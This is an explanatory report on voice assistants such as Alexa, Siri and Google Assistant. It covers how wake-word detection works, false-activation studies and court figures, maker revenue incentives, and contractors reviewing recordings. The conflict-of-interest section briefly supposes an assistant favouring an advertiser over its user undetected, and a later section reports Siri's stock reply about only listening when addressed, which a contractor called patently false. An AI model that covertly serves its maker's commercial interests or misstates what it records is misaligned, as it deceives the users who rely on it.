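# Voice assistants: do they serve their users or their makers' interest in data?

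## What happens to speech after a voice assistant hears it?

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers them or carries them out. Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant are the best-known examples. An assistant can run on a phone, in a car, on a television or on a smart speaker, a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. Amazon introduced its smart speaker, the Echo, in 2014. Amazon (2025) counts more than 600 million Alexa devices.

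People use voice assistants to set timers, play music and turn on lights, which matters most to those who cannot easily reach a switch. Most of the processing takes place on servers run by the companies that design and operate the assistants (the makers), so a question about the weather can leave behind a voice recording, a transcript of it and a link to an account. The account belongs to the registered user, who set up the device and accepted its terms. The device can also record bystanders, such as a partner, child or guest, who usually have not accepted any terms.

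Users, journalists and regulators have argued for years over whether makers take more from this arrangement than they should. The answer depends on where the speech goes, and following a single request is enough to show this.

### One request, step by step

When someone in a kitchen says, "Alexa, what's the weather?", the device's microphones are already on. Before any audio leaves the kitchen, the device holds a few seconds of sound in a buffer, a small temporary memory, and checks it for the wake word. This is the word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", that makes the device start recording a request.

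Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Echo running software from October 2019 and decrypted its traffic with Amazon's servers. The Echo's wake word detector was a small program, and its model for the word "Computer" took up less than 2 megabytes. It scored each stretch of sound from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to contain the wake word. Above 0.57, the Echo began a recording. Between 0.1 and 0.57, it logged a near miss, kept its light off and uploaded no audio. While the Echo was playing music or carrying a call, the threshold for recording dropped to 0.43.

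Because the detector only estimates the probability that someone said the wake word, it can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a spoken wake word, or it can start recording when nobody said it, which is called a false activation (Amazon's term is "false wake", Google's "false accept"). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false activations, so setting it at 0.57 involves deciding whether to give more weight to the inconvenience of people the device fails to hear or of people it records by mistake.

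Once the Echo accepted a sound as the wake word, it switched on its light, began streaming audio and sent the servers the wake word's expected position in the stream. The stream began about half a second before the wake word, so it included the end of anything people were saying just before it.

The servers then checked for the wake word again, with a more powerful detector. Amazon added this second stage in 2017, and Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft used one too. If the servers didn't detect the wake word, they signalled the device to stop uploading. That took a second or two, by which time the Echo had uploaded at least that much sound. If the servers also detected a wake word that nobody had said, the Echo could easily upload ten seconds of sound or more.

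The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains the reason for the two stages in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Developers tend to set the threshold on the device fairly low, so that it almost always responds when the user says the wake word, and leave the stricter check to the server. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the stricter check happens only after the audio has left the home. Even when the server catches a false activation, the audio has already been uploaded.

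For the weather question, both checks succeed. The servers turn the speech into text. In the older design, language software then extracts an intention (give a forecast) and the details it needs (which place, which day). If an outside company's app supplies the forecast, that company may get the postcode and the text of the request but, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, not the recording. The servers write a reply, convert it to speech and send it back as a sound file. They also signal the Echo to stop transmitting from its microphones. The light goes off when the reply has played.

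Schönherr and colleagues also checked whether a speaker's light reliably showed when it was sending sound. The Echo sent microphone sound only while its light was on. Their analysis of network traffic suggested the same of the other speakers they tested, except one from Xiaomi, which seemed to upload near misses with its light off. For those devices, at that date, the measurements are evidence against the popular suspicion that speakers stream everything said near them.

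### What stays behind

After the user gets the forecast, Amazon keeps the recording and transcript with the user's account, where the user can replay or delete them. It may also keep other records, such as the actions Alexa took and the products the user searched for. Retention, meaning how long a maker keeps such data, differs by maker and by setting.

Employees or contractors review some of this material, listening to recordings or reading transcripts to label them and grade the assistant. Amazon describes the share as "an extremely small sample" and gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa mistook a question about Austin for one about Boston. The corrected example can then help train the software. Training also uses interactions that no person has looked at, and Amazon may keep using a system it trained on a recording after deleting the recording.

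Recordings, transcripts and the link to a user's account are each useful to the maker in different ways. Recordings contain accents, kitchen noise and half-finished sentences, which a speech recogniser must be trained to handle. Transcripts are most useful when they contain errors that reviewers can correct. In an EDPB example, a user has to repeat a command three times, and reviewers then correct the three transcripts, which the maker adds to its training data. The link to an account allows personalisation, so a user who once mentioned liking Thai food may hear about Thai restaurants. It also makes the same words useful for selling. Amazon says that someone who asks Alexa to order paper towels might later get ads for cleaning products, and that shopping requests may help improve its product search.

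### What language models changed

In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of the assistant that runs on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The old Alexa matched each request to a command that developers had defined in advance. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) explains that the new version uses a routing system to send each request to a suitable model, such as Amazon's Nova or Anthropic's Claude. A model then selects from what Amazon calls "experts", bundles of software that each handle one kind of task, and fills in the details the task requires.

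The start of the process has also changed. In a conference talk that Kazuya published as an automatic transcript, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Alexa+ engineer Luu Tran explained that, to respond faster, the system starts gathering context when someone says "Alexa", before the next word arrives. It looks up which device is being used, the time zone (in case the question is about the weather), and the user's account. The recording used to supply most of the information in a request, but now it triggers a search of data Amazon already holds.

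Joining Alexa+ also switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may then mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. The wake word was the one clear sign that a person meant to be recorded, and this setting is designed to let recording start without it. Follow Up Mode is on by default, meaning it stays on unless the user switches it off. Data collection that works this way is called opt-out, while collection that stays off until the user agrees is called opt-in.

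The newest Echo devices, however, have chips that do more processing on the device. Amazon credits one of these chips with improving wake word detection by more than 50%, a figure that does not separate missed wake words from false activations. Full on-device processing would handle a request on the user's own hardware without sending the audio to the maker, but these devices still send the recording of the request to Amazon's servers. Users can now also give Alexa+ emails, documents and notes to remember, so Amazon receives more data along with the recordings. Amazon is also turning Alexa+ into an agentic assistant, one that uses the user's accounts and data to carry out tasks such as buying, booking or sending. In Amazon's example, a user's oven breaks and Alexa+ would find a repairer online, arrange the visit and report back.

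### Who pays for the answer

Users don't pay for each question they ask a voice assistant, so its maker has to earn money in other ways. Apple sells the phones and speakers that Siri runs on. Google's parent company earns most of its revenue from advertising, although *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found no official documentation, as of May 2026, of paid advertising inside Google's Gemini app. Amazon, a retailer, hoped people would shop by voice.

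Users mostly asked for timers and the weather. Fortune (2022), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put the annual operating losses of Amazon's devices unit at more than $5 billion in recent years. A later *Journal* investigation, summarised by GeekWire, found that the unit lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Both figures come from internal documents that the newspaper obtained. As Futurism pointed out, the unit also sold Kindle readers, Fire TV sticks and Ring doorbells, so the figures cover more than Alexa, though they are often quoted as Alexa's losses.

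Amazon carried these losses for years partly because of a measure it called "downstream impact", by which it credited a device with what its owners went on to spend elsewhere at Amazon. In its reply to the *Journal*'s report, Amazon did not dispute the principle. It said that it looks at how its businesses help each other grow, and that the devices unit had built many profitable businesses. By this measure, a speaker that loses money can still benefit Amazon if it brings in orders and subscriptions.

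Alexa+, the newer assistant, fits that logic better. It costs $19.99 a month but is free with Prime, Amazon's membership scheme, which gives members another reason to stay. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reported that more than 400 million customers had used Amazon's shopping assistant in a year, and that American users spent 50% more per order than non-users. The spending figure comes from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and does not show that the assistant caused the extra spending, since keen shoppers may be more likely to use it. Jassy also said that the assistant differs from rival shopping agents because it already has the customer's purchase history, address and payment details.

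### Where interests part

None of this is improper in itself. A maker can earn money by improving its assistant, which also benefits the user. A conflict of interest arises when the maker gains from the assistant doing something that isn't best for the user.

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) proposes finding the line by asking what the maker is optimising. Feedback that tracks benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect stand-in for that benefit, and relying on them is at first a question of competence. The real conflict comes from measures of engagement tied to keeping users or making money from them. Lange has in mind AI assistants that people use for months, but the distinction also works for a kitchen speaker. A corrected transcript of "Austin" is feedback that tracks benefit. "Downstream impact" looks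 like a measure of the last kind, though Amazon is known only to have used it to justify budgets, not to shape Alexa's answers.

Lange goes further and argues that a conflict of interest is wrong even when it does no harm, much as a trustee who invests a client's money in her own venture is at fault even if the venture prospers. That standard comes from trustees' duty of loyalty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the person they serve ahead of their own. Conversational assistants and their makers generally have no such duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that an assistant could favour an advertiser over its user without the user finding out. So for now, a conflict is a reason to look closely at what a maker did, but it doesn't by itself show whether users lost anything.

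*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a game-theoretic study, points out that a system that slants its recommendations too far drives its users away, so the two sides' interests partly align. This gives users some protection, but only if they notice the problem. Hardly anyone notices a transcript stored on a server, though people do notice bad recommendations.

Speech recognition most clearly benefits both users and makers. Advertising mostly serves the maker, which can argue that ads help to pay for cheap devices, but users don't ask about the weather in order to be profiled. Many cases fall in between, and one from the Echo study shows how a feature that helps users can also give the maker data about them. To stop television commercials from waking the device, the Echo stored acoustic fingerprints of about 50 sounds, mostly Amazon's own current ads. But it also reported back to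 Amazon which fingerprints it had matched, and Schönherr and colleagues warned that such reports could reveal what a household watches. They showed that the Echo sent these reports, but not that Amazon had used them to build viewing profiles.

Engineers need recordings from false activations to make the detector more accurate, which would help everybody, but these recordings come from people who were not talking to the device. The EDPB recommends that makers immediately delete any such recording they discover and not use it for anything.

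### Three tests

Sorting uses by who gains leaves a lot to judgement, so it helps to put the same three questions to each practice.

One test is whether the data was needed for what the user asked. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers it necessary to capture the request, transcribe it, interpret it and prepare a reply. It does not consider product improvement necessary, because the assistant already works out of the box, and it never counts advertising as something the user requested. Its guidelines are regulators' reading of European law and do not bind an American court, but their description of what a request requires is useful elsewhere too. Answering the weather question requires the recording, the text and a location for a few seconds. Keeping the recording afterwards fails this test. That does not make it wrong, but the maker needs some other justification.

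*Would a plainly informed user have accepted the use?* A plainly informed user is one who was told in a sentence or two what would happen. We learn little about this when people click through a 30-page privacy policy, an example the EDPB uses, or leave a default alone. We learn more from what they choose when a maker asks about one use at a time, and from how they react when they find out about a practice later. The question is harder to answer for bystanders, because usually nobody asked them anything.

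Only the maker's conduct can show whose interests prevailed when the user's wishes conflicted with the maker's. For example, a user may tell the device to forget something the maker has a reason to keep, or a household may want fewer accidental recordings while the maker wants a speaker that always responds. The evidence of conduct is uneven. An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account of what happened. A company that settles without admitting anything may have done what it was accused of, or may just have wanted the case to end. A court's finding carries more weight, but only on the facts and law it dealt with. A laboratory measurement can establish what a device did, but not why its maker built it that way.

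## How often do assistants record by mistake?

An Amazon Echo records by mistake two or three times a month on average, according to figures that emerged in a lawsuit against Amazon. In laboratory tests, researchers played television to smart speakers for days, and the worst devices recorded by mistake every few hours. Both results are credible because the rate depends on how the maker has set the detector, how much speech reaches the device and what one counts.

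### Setting the threshold

The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues took apart lowered its threshold for detecting the wake word from 0.57 to 0.43 while it was playing music. Suppose someone calls "Alexa" over a loud song and the detector scores the call at 0.50. The Echo responds, which it would not have done at 0.57. But if a guest mentions "a lesson" during the same song and that also scores 0.50, the Echo records the guest by mistake.

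To reduce both missed requests and false activations, engineers need a detector that gives the wake word and similar sounds clearly different scores. A program small enough to run on a cheap speaker can do this only to a limited extent.

Voice assistants sometimes miss their wake word and sometimes activate when nobody has said it. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played programmes to Echo Dots that had "Computer" as their wake word. The subtitles contained the word 60 times, but only 12 of those uses activated a device. "Comparisons", "come here" and "going camping" also activated devices several times. The researchers took the misses as a sign that Amazon was trying to ignore "computer" in ordinary conversation, which makes sense for such a common word.

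### Two experiments with television

Dubois and colleagues shut seven smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played them 217 episodes of 12 Netflix shows, which ran for 134 hours and contained about a million words of dialogue. A camera filmed the lights that come on when a device activates. The researchers compared the film with network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, with the makers' own logs of recordings. They then checked the subtitles around each activation and excluded it if anyone had said the wake word. They played all the episodes twice in Boston and twice in London, in late 2019 and early 2020, and later played the scenes that had caused false activations again, ten more times for most devices.

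In Boston, a speaker running Microsoft's Cortana had the most false activations (54), followed by a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" (53) and Apple's HomePod (51). On their project page, Dubois and colleagues give the rates for these devices as about 0.4 an hour, which matches the counts divided by 134 hours of television. But the team played every programme twice and counted a scene only once if it activated the same device both times. The rate per hour of television played was therefore between 0.2 and 0.4, or one false activation every two and a half to five hours.

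The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95 false activations an hour, but only for the worst pairing of device and show, the Echo and the drama *Riverdale*. News reports from February 2020 of up to 19 false activations a day were based on preliminary results, which the team replaced that July after improving its analysis.

Most scenes activated a device in fewer than a quarter of the repeats. Sounds that score close to the threshold would behave this way, because a little noise in the microphone can determine whether the device activates. This inconsistency also makes it hard for a household to learn which phrases to avoid. Half of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least four seconds and a tenth lasted at least ten seconds, which is long enough to catch a sentence or two of a private conversation.

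*Narcos*, a crime drama with a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused more false activations per word than any other show. Dubois and colleagues concluded that people who don't speak English clearly, or who sit further from the device, may face a higher risk of being recorded by mistake. They couldn't test this properly because so few of the false activations were repeatable.

Schönherr and colleagues used a similar method on a wider range of sounds. They put 11 smart speakers from eight makers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each device's indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of five television shows, four news programmes and four collections of speech that engineers use to train software, one of them recorded at dinner parties. They played each sample twice. The team replayed every suspicious scene ten times, and two reviewers confirmed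 that nobody had said the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander".

The table covers the seven devices with English wake words, over 13 days of audio. The counts come from the bottom row of the results table in Schönherr and colleagues. The totals in their text are slightly lower, such as 99 for "Alexa" and 57 for "Amazon", because they leave out the dinner parties.

| Wake word | False activations | Hours of audio per false activation | A sound that caused one |
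|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana | 198 | 1.6 | "Montana" |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 | "a lesson" |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 | "commuter" |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 | a ringing phone |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 | "Eddard" |
| OK Google | 23 | 14 | "OK, cool" |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 | "a city" |

The two studies agree about Cortana but disagree about Apple's HomePod. It was among the worst devices in Dubois and colleagues' Boston tests, with 51 false activations in 134 hours of programmes, but the best in Schönherr and colleagues' chamber, with 9 in 312 hours. This may be partly because Schönherr and colleagues dropped any scene that failed to activate the device again, while Dubois and colleagues counted every activation they filmed. The programmes, rooms and software versions also differed, so neither study is a sound basis for ranking the makers.

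A false activation also matters less if the maker's server catches it. Schönherr and colleagues counted an activation as having passed the server check if the light stayed on for more than two seconds or the assistant answered. By that measure, about half of the false activations got past the server, although the share varied with the wake word. Microsoft's server let through only 8 of Cortana's 197, so although the Cortana device activated by mistake most often, it was far from sending its maker the most conversation. An Echo uploaded a second or two of sound if the server rejected the activation, and ten seconds or more if it didn't.

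On their project page, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues illustrate each outcome with dialogue from *Game of Thrones*. Both the Echo and Amazon's server misrecognized "a letter" as "Alexa". The Echo made the same error with "We like some privacy", but the server did not.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues first announced a public collection of more than 1,000 verified sounds that set off smart speakers by mistake. The journal version, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022), gives the total as more than 350, which is the better figure to cite.

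### What Amazon's own figures imply

Neither experiment shows how often a device makes this mistake in an ordinary home. The best evidence on that comes from *Garner v. Amazon*, a lawsuit over Alexa recordings, and in particular from the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Robert Lasnik wrote there that an Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has detected the wake word. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so this is roughly one decision a second, day and night. About one decision in a million is a false activation:

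2,400,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.4 false activations per device per month

The plaintiffs' evidence suggested a similar rate, between one and three false activations per device each month. Lasnik also wrote that about 1% of recordings came from false activations. If 2.4 false activations are 1% of a device's monthly recordings, the device makes 240 recordings a month, or about eight a day. That seems reasonable for a household that asks for timers, music and the weather, so the figures are consistent. But they may all come from the same Amazon documents, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

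The same mistaken recordings give an error rate of one in a million when divided by the number of seconds in which the device could have gone wrong, and one in a hundred when divided by the number of recordings it made. Amazon used the phrase "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to call false activations "very rare" in public, since most people would eventually experience one.

These are not trial findings. Amazon had asked Lasnik to decide the case without a trial, and at that stage a judge must read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

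The numbers fit together less well across all devices. Amazon had sold more than 100 million Alexa devices by 2019, according to a company figure that Schönherr and colleagues cite. If all of them were in use, a rate of 2.4 false activations per device a month would produce 240 million every month. The plaintiffs' evidence put the total since Alexa's introduction in 2014 at "hundreds of millions", which those devices would reach within a few months. Many devices go unused, but even 10 million working ones would produce 288 million false activations a year.

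The total looks too low, perhaps by a wide margin. It might cover only the false activations that Amazon identified, or only some of the years, but the order does not resolve this. The rate per device is the safer figure because it is consistent with the 1% share and with a believable amount of daily use.

Individual homes can also differ widely from the average. Lasnik remarked that a household with a member who was called Alexa or drove a Lexus could expect false activations at least daily. The laboratory studies would have left out most remarks addressed to a person called Alexa, because the speaker did say the wake word.

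In October 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Google to produce a comparable figure from its own logs. The *Order re Modified Sampling Protocol* required Google to draw 10,000 requests supposedly started by a wake word from one random day in each of 26 quarters, then report how many of the 260,000 had no wake word in the transcript. Google had offered to sample 12,500 requests, while the plaintiffs had wanted more than 20 million. No result appears to be public. The count would miss some false activations, because the transcription software can repeat the detector's mistake and transcribe "OK, cool" as "OK Google".

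### Why the laboratory rates are higher

Homes are quiet for much of the day, while the devices in the experiments were exposed to almost continuous speech, but this difference explains only part of the gap. In Schönherr and colleagues' test, the "Alexa" device had one false activation for every 3.1 hours of audio. At that rate, seven and a half hours of speech a month, or a quarter of an hour a day, would cause 2.4 false activations, and most households talk or watch television for longer than that.

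The experiments were also designed to find mistakes. Both teams played everything twice, and a sound could be listed even if it activated a device only once. Schönherr and colleagues put the devices within a metre of the loudspeaker. Their material included invented languages, unusual names and volunteers reading old books aloud, all of which may have been rare in the detectors' training data.

Makers have probably improved their detectors since then, too. Dubois and colleagues noticed that the Echo Dots reacted less often in February 2020 to scenes that had reliably activated them the previous November. They suspected that Amazon was adapting its detection to what the devices picked up, possibly by building profiles of voices, but couldn't rule out other causes. Lasnik didn't say in his order when Amazon measured the one-in-a-million rate, or whether it includes false activations that the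 server's check caught. If it counts only the mistakes that got past the server, it leaves out about half of the false activations on the device.

The best available estimate for an ordinary household is a few false activations per device per month. The experiments are more useful for what Amazon's averages leave out, such as which sounds cause the mistakes, how long the recordings last and how much of each one reaches the maker.

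### Assistants built on language models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with Alexa+ or its competitors. The recent measurements come from developers who tested parts of a system on their own speech collections, and they show that the old trade-off remains.

*Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026), from Samsung's American research laboratory, calls false activations "a persistent challenge". The researchers collected 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human labellers had marked 1,309 as unintentional. Because this set was assembled for testing, the 36% share does not measure how often assistants activate by mistake in homes. The researchers gave a general-purpose language model the transcript, details of the sound and information about the device, and asked it whether the user had meant to activate the assistant.

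Here a request was blocked when the model's confidence that the activation was a mistake reached a threshold. At a threshold of 85%, the model caught 55% of the false activations, but it also blocked 6% of the real requests with clean audio and 21% of those with background noise or other problems. At 95%, it blocked none of the clean requests but caught only 3% of the false activations. Although this language model has 14 billion parameters, it involves the same trade-off between catching false activations and accepting real requests as the small program on the 2019 Echo.

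Saraswat and colleagues added a layer that notes how users react, for example by saying "stop" or by repeating a request that the assistant ignored, and stores on the device a description of the conditions. At a threshold of 90%, this raised the share of false activations caught from 25% to 41% and lowered the share of noisy real requests blocked from 11% to 6.5%. The second result slightly overstates the system's performance because the test included some of the cases it had learned from.

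This kind of check runs after the assistant has turned speech into text. It can stop the assistant from answering a remark meant for someone else, but the assistant has already recorded it. The check may even make false activations harder to notice, since an unexpected answer is one of the few signs a household gets.

Other developers want to do without the wake word. In *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's software, from Attention Labs, which tries to work out from the conversation whether a person is talking to the device. It runs on the device and decides before anything is transcribed, which avoids the problem with Samsung's approach. Using sound alone, it missed 17% of the speech meant for the device, and 11% of the speech it let through was meant for somebody else. With a camera, these figures fell to 7% and 3%. The company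 chose the 60 hours of test conversation to include ambiguous remarks, so the error rates in a quiet kitchen could be much lower.

It is difficult to tell whom a person is addressing because "turn that on" sounds the same whether said to a speaker or to a spouse. When Kim and colleagues prevented the camera version from using the previous few exchanges, its combined accuracy score fell from 0.95 to 0.57. Alexa+ faces a similar problem in Follow Up Mode, and Amazon has not said how often it makes mistakes there.

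A third design, described in *SELMA* (2025), uses a single speech language model to detect the wake word, determine whether speech is meant for the device and transcribe it. The model was more accurate on test data than separate systems built for each task, but this does not show how often such an assistant would record a family by mistake.

### Are the mistakes deliberate?

The 2020 experiments give little support to some users' suspicion that false activations are deliberate, a way for makers to collect speech that users wouldn't have chosen to share. Dubois and colleagues looked for constant recording and secret wake words, and found neither. The activations they filmed matched Amazon's and Google's logs in more than 96% of cases. In four cases a device lit up but the maker's log showed no recording, though for three of these the network traffic suggested that the device had sent audio.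 One recording appeared in a log although the camera had captured no light. The team thought such recordings too rare to make hidden recording a significant risk. They couldn't check the HomePod as thoroughly, because Apple offered no log and the device's ordinary traffic hid any uploads.

Makers also spent money on preventing false activations, which they would not have done if they wanted as many accidental recordings as possible. Besides running the server check, Amazon sent about 40 new acoustic fingerprints of advertisements to each device every week and kept a larger set on its servers. If someone says "Alexa" on live television, Amazon's servers receive identical sounds from many homes at once and signal the devices to stop. In April 2020 Google began letting users adjust how readily their devices respond to the wake word.

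The maker would also have had to pay for false activations. Kim and colleagues point out that each one that isn't caught uses computing power for transcription, a language model and a spoken reply. False activations also annoy the assistant's owner, for example when they interrupt dinner.

Still, a maker that doesn't cause false activations on purpose can accept more of them than its users would like. Schönherr and colleagues recommended wake words of two words, such as "Hey Siri", because saying the extra word is hardly any trouble for users. Length isn't the only factor, since "Echo" caused fewer false activations than "Cortana" with or without "Hey". But the researchers found that makers had often chosen wake words for reasons such as marketing. Amazon's most familiar wake word is the product's name, and it caused four times as many false activations as Google's in the same test. Dubois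 and colleagues suggested moving the server's stricter check onto the device, so that the device could reject a false activation before sending any sound.

The stronger complaint is that makers kept recordings after identifying them as mistakes. When Schönherr and colleagues requested their own data, Amazon and Google both included false activations that the server had rejected. Amazon labelled them "Audio was not intended for Alexa". According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, Amazon's published FAQs had disclosed since at least 2019 that it kept such audio in the same way as other recordings.

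The plaintiffs in a similar case against Google go further, alleging that Google knew its assistant often recorded people by mistake and purposefully used the audio to train its models, according to the summary in MLex's *Plaintiffs oppose Google motion for judgment in US suit over voice-activated devices* (2025). Google argued that its privacy policy had never made any promise about this audio, according to MLex's *Google moves for judgment in US lawsuit over voice-activated devices* (2025). That argument concerns what Google owed its users and doesn't address whether the allegation is true.

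Engineers can improve a detector by training it on these recordings, but they can also find sounds that fool it elsewhere. The two research teams found hundreds in television programmes and existing collections of speech.

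## Who listened to the recordings?

Thousands of employees and contractors listened to what people said to Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant and Cortana, and before 2019 none of the makers had plainly told their users. Journalists exposed the practice one company at a time. In April 2019 Bloomberg described Amazon's programme in an article that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reprinted. In July the Flemish public broadcaster VRT NWS reported on Google in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, and The Guardian reported on Apple. In August Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on Microsoft, and Bloomberg covered Facebook in *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* (Frier, 2019).

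Most of the workers who were sources for these articles stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or had signed confidentiality agreements. VRT NWS and Motherboard also obtained recordings. All five companies confirmed that people reviewed their users' audio, but the workers' accounts of what they heard are harder to check.

### The work

Amazon's reviewers each got through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour day, according to two of them in Bucharest. That is about one clip every half minute. Their colleagues, a mix of Amazon employees and contractors, worked in places such as Boston, Costa Rica and India. Most of the work was dull. One worker in Boston searched stored recordings for phrases such as "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the singer.

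At Google, software drafted a transcript and a contractor corrected it, including coughs and commas, and noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. VRT NWS reported that thousands of people did this worldwide, about a dozen of them for Dutch. One contractor transcribed around 1,000 clips a week, according to Fox News.

Apple's contractors graded Siri on whether the user had meant to activate it, whether it could have been expected to help, and whether its reply was appropriate. One later described a quota of more than 1,000 recordings a shift, most of them ordinary commands, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*.

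Microsoft's contractors heard commands to Cortana and snippets of phone calls that Skype was translating, typically five to ten seconds long. They picked the best of several machine translations of the calls or wrote their own. Morris (2019) reported in *Microsoft Listened to Xbox Players, Including Children, Contractors Say* that contractors had also listened to people using the Xbox games console. At Facebook, hundreds of contractors transcribed voice chats from the Messenger app to check the software's transcripts. That programme involved no wake word.

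Reviewers also heard many conversations not meant for an assistant. VRT NWS listened to more than 1,000 leaked Google clips and found 153, or about 15%, in which nobody had given the command. An Amazon reviewer said each reviewer transcribed up to 100 such recordings a day, roughly a tenth of the recordings in a full shift. Nobody published a comparable percentage for Apple, but The Guardian's source said the Apple Watch activated by mistake remarkably often and could record for 30 seconds.

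These shares are far higher than the 1% of Alexa recordings that came from false activations, according to the court order in *Garner v. Amazon*. The way recordings were chosen for review may explain part of the gap. VRT NWS reported that Google sent reviewers commands its software had difficulty analysing, and accidentally recorded conversation is hard to interpret as a command. If Amazon's 1% and the reviewer's figure of a tenth are both right, Amazon's reviewers heard about ten times as many false activations as they would have in a random sample. This comparison is rough because the reviewer's figure is a maximum and the two figures may describe different years.

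A small sample can contain a disproportionate number of the recordings people would least like a stranger to hear, which weakens the makers' usual defence that reviewers heard only a tiny share. Google put its share at about 0.2% of clips and Apple at less than 1% of daily activations.

Reviewers can also hear clips from most homes while listening to only a tiny share of all recordings. Amazon's figures imply that an average Alexa device makes about 240 recordings a month, or 2,880 a year. If a Google speaker made as many and Google chose clips at random, reviewers would hear about six a year from each device.

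### Names, numbers and addresses

Amazon told Bloomberg that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a person or account. But Bloomberg saw a screenshot in which clips came with an account number, the user's first name and the device's serial number. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some team members could also see users' geographic coordinates and type them into mapping software to find a home address (noted in Price, 2019, *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*). Amazon's statement was accurate only if a search that takes a few seconds doesn't count as direct access.

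Apple removed the user's Apple ID from recordings, but the Guardian's source said they came with location, contact details and app data. This information could help a reviewer judge whether Siri had done what the user asked. Google replaced the user's name with a serial number, and Microsoft said it took steps to remove user and device identifiers.

Those steps could not remove what people said aloud. Reporters at VRT NWS used addresses and other details in the clips to trace the speakers, then played them the recordings. One couple in Waasmunster recognised their son and grandchild. Google required accurate transcripts, so reviewers who did not know how to spell a name, company or address looked it up on Google or Facebook, and often found out who was speaking.

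### Why use people at all?

Software cannot identify the false activations that got past both of its checks, because it would have rejected any it could identify. Somebody therefore has to listen to a clip and note that nobody said the wake word before engineers can use it to retrain the detector. Similarly, a recogniser that transcribes "Austin" as "Boston" cannot find the error from its own transcript.

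Each new language has its own words and phrases that a voice assistant can mistake for its wake word. Bloomberg's examples were the French "avec sa", which can sound like "Alexa", and the Spanish "hecho", which can sound like "Echo". English recordings contain few examples of either, so Amazon needed recordings of French and Spanish speakers, as well as people who understood those languages.

Human review could benefit users, for example by reducing accidental recordings. That benefit explains why makers hired people to listen, but it doesn't explain why they said so little about them.

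Amazon's FAQ said it used requests to train its speech recognition and language systems. Apple said Siri data helped Siri recognise what people say, and Skype's website described how Microsoft analysed sentences and corrected transcripts. Google disclosed that it stored recordings, but MIT Technology Review (2019) found no mention of human contractors on Google's privacy policy page. Facebook's data policy did not mention audio at all. Most of these statements were true, but most readers would have assumed that a machine did the work. When people asked Siri whether it was always listening, its stock reply was that it listened only when they were talking to it. The contractor who spoke to The Guardian called this patently false, because Siri activated by mistake so often.

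Makers can label recordings without this vagueness. The worry that informed users would refuse doesn't justify it, because a use that depends on people not knowing about it fails the test of what a plainly informed user would accept. A better objection to asking first is that people who agree may differ from people who don't. If few users with a strong accent agree, the assistant may keep misunderstanding them. Makers can partly correct for this by paying people from under-represented groups to contribute speech, although recruits who know they are recording will produce few natural false activations.

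The main reason to use contractors is that outside firms can supply speakers of many languages without the maker having to hire them all. But Amazon used its own employees for some of this work, and Apple later promised to use only employees, so contractors were convenient rather than necessary. It also isn't clear that using only employees is safer. Amazon's teams, which included both employees and contractors, shared amusing clips in internal chat rooms.

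Supervision probably matters more than who employs the reviewers. Microsoft let some contractors listen at home, and the one who leaked files to Motherboard said the leak itself proved how loosely the company protected the files. Sophos, a security company, relayed the account of a contractor who reviewed clips from home in Beijing. He logged in with a simple username and password, which he said new contractors received in an unencrypted email. Everyone who joined in the same year had the same password.

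Reviewers needed some information about the user. A contractor grading "call Mum" has to know which contact Siri rang, and one grading "find a pharmacy near me" needs a rough location. Neither task requires the owner's first name or the device's serial number.

Reducing false activations requires even less, since a reviewer can tell from a second or two of sound whether anybody said "Alexa". Yet Amazon required reviewers to transcribe recordings even when the activation was a mistake. Transcribing the rest of the conversation could help Alexa recognise speech in general, but it would do little to prevent false activations. So reducing false activations, the purpose that most clearly served the people recorded, did not justify everything Amazon had reviewers do with the recordings.

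### The reviewers' position

Reviewers sometimes heard disturbing recordings. Two people at Amazon believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said they had asked for guidance and been told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. Some reviewers described such clips to colleagues in the chat rooms to relieve stress.

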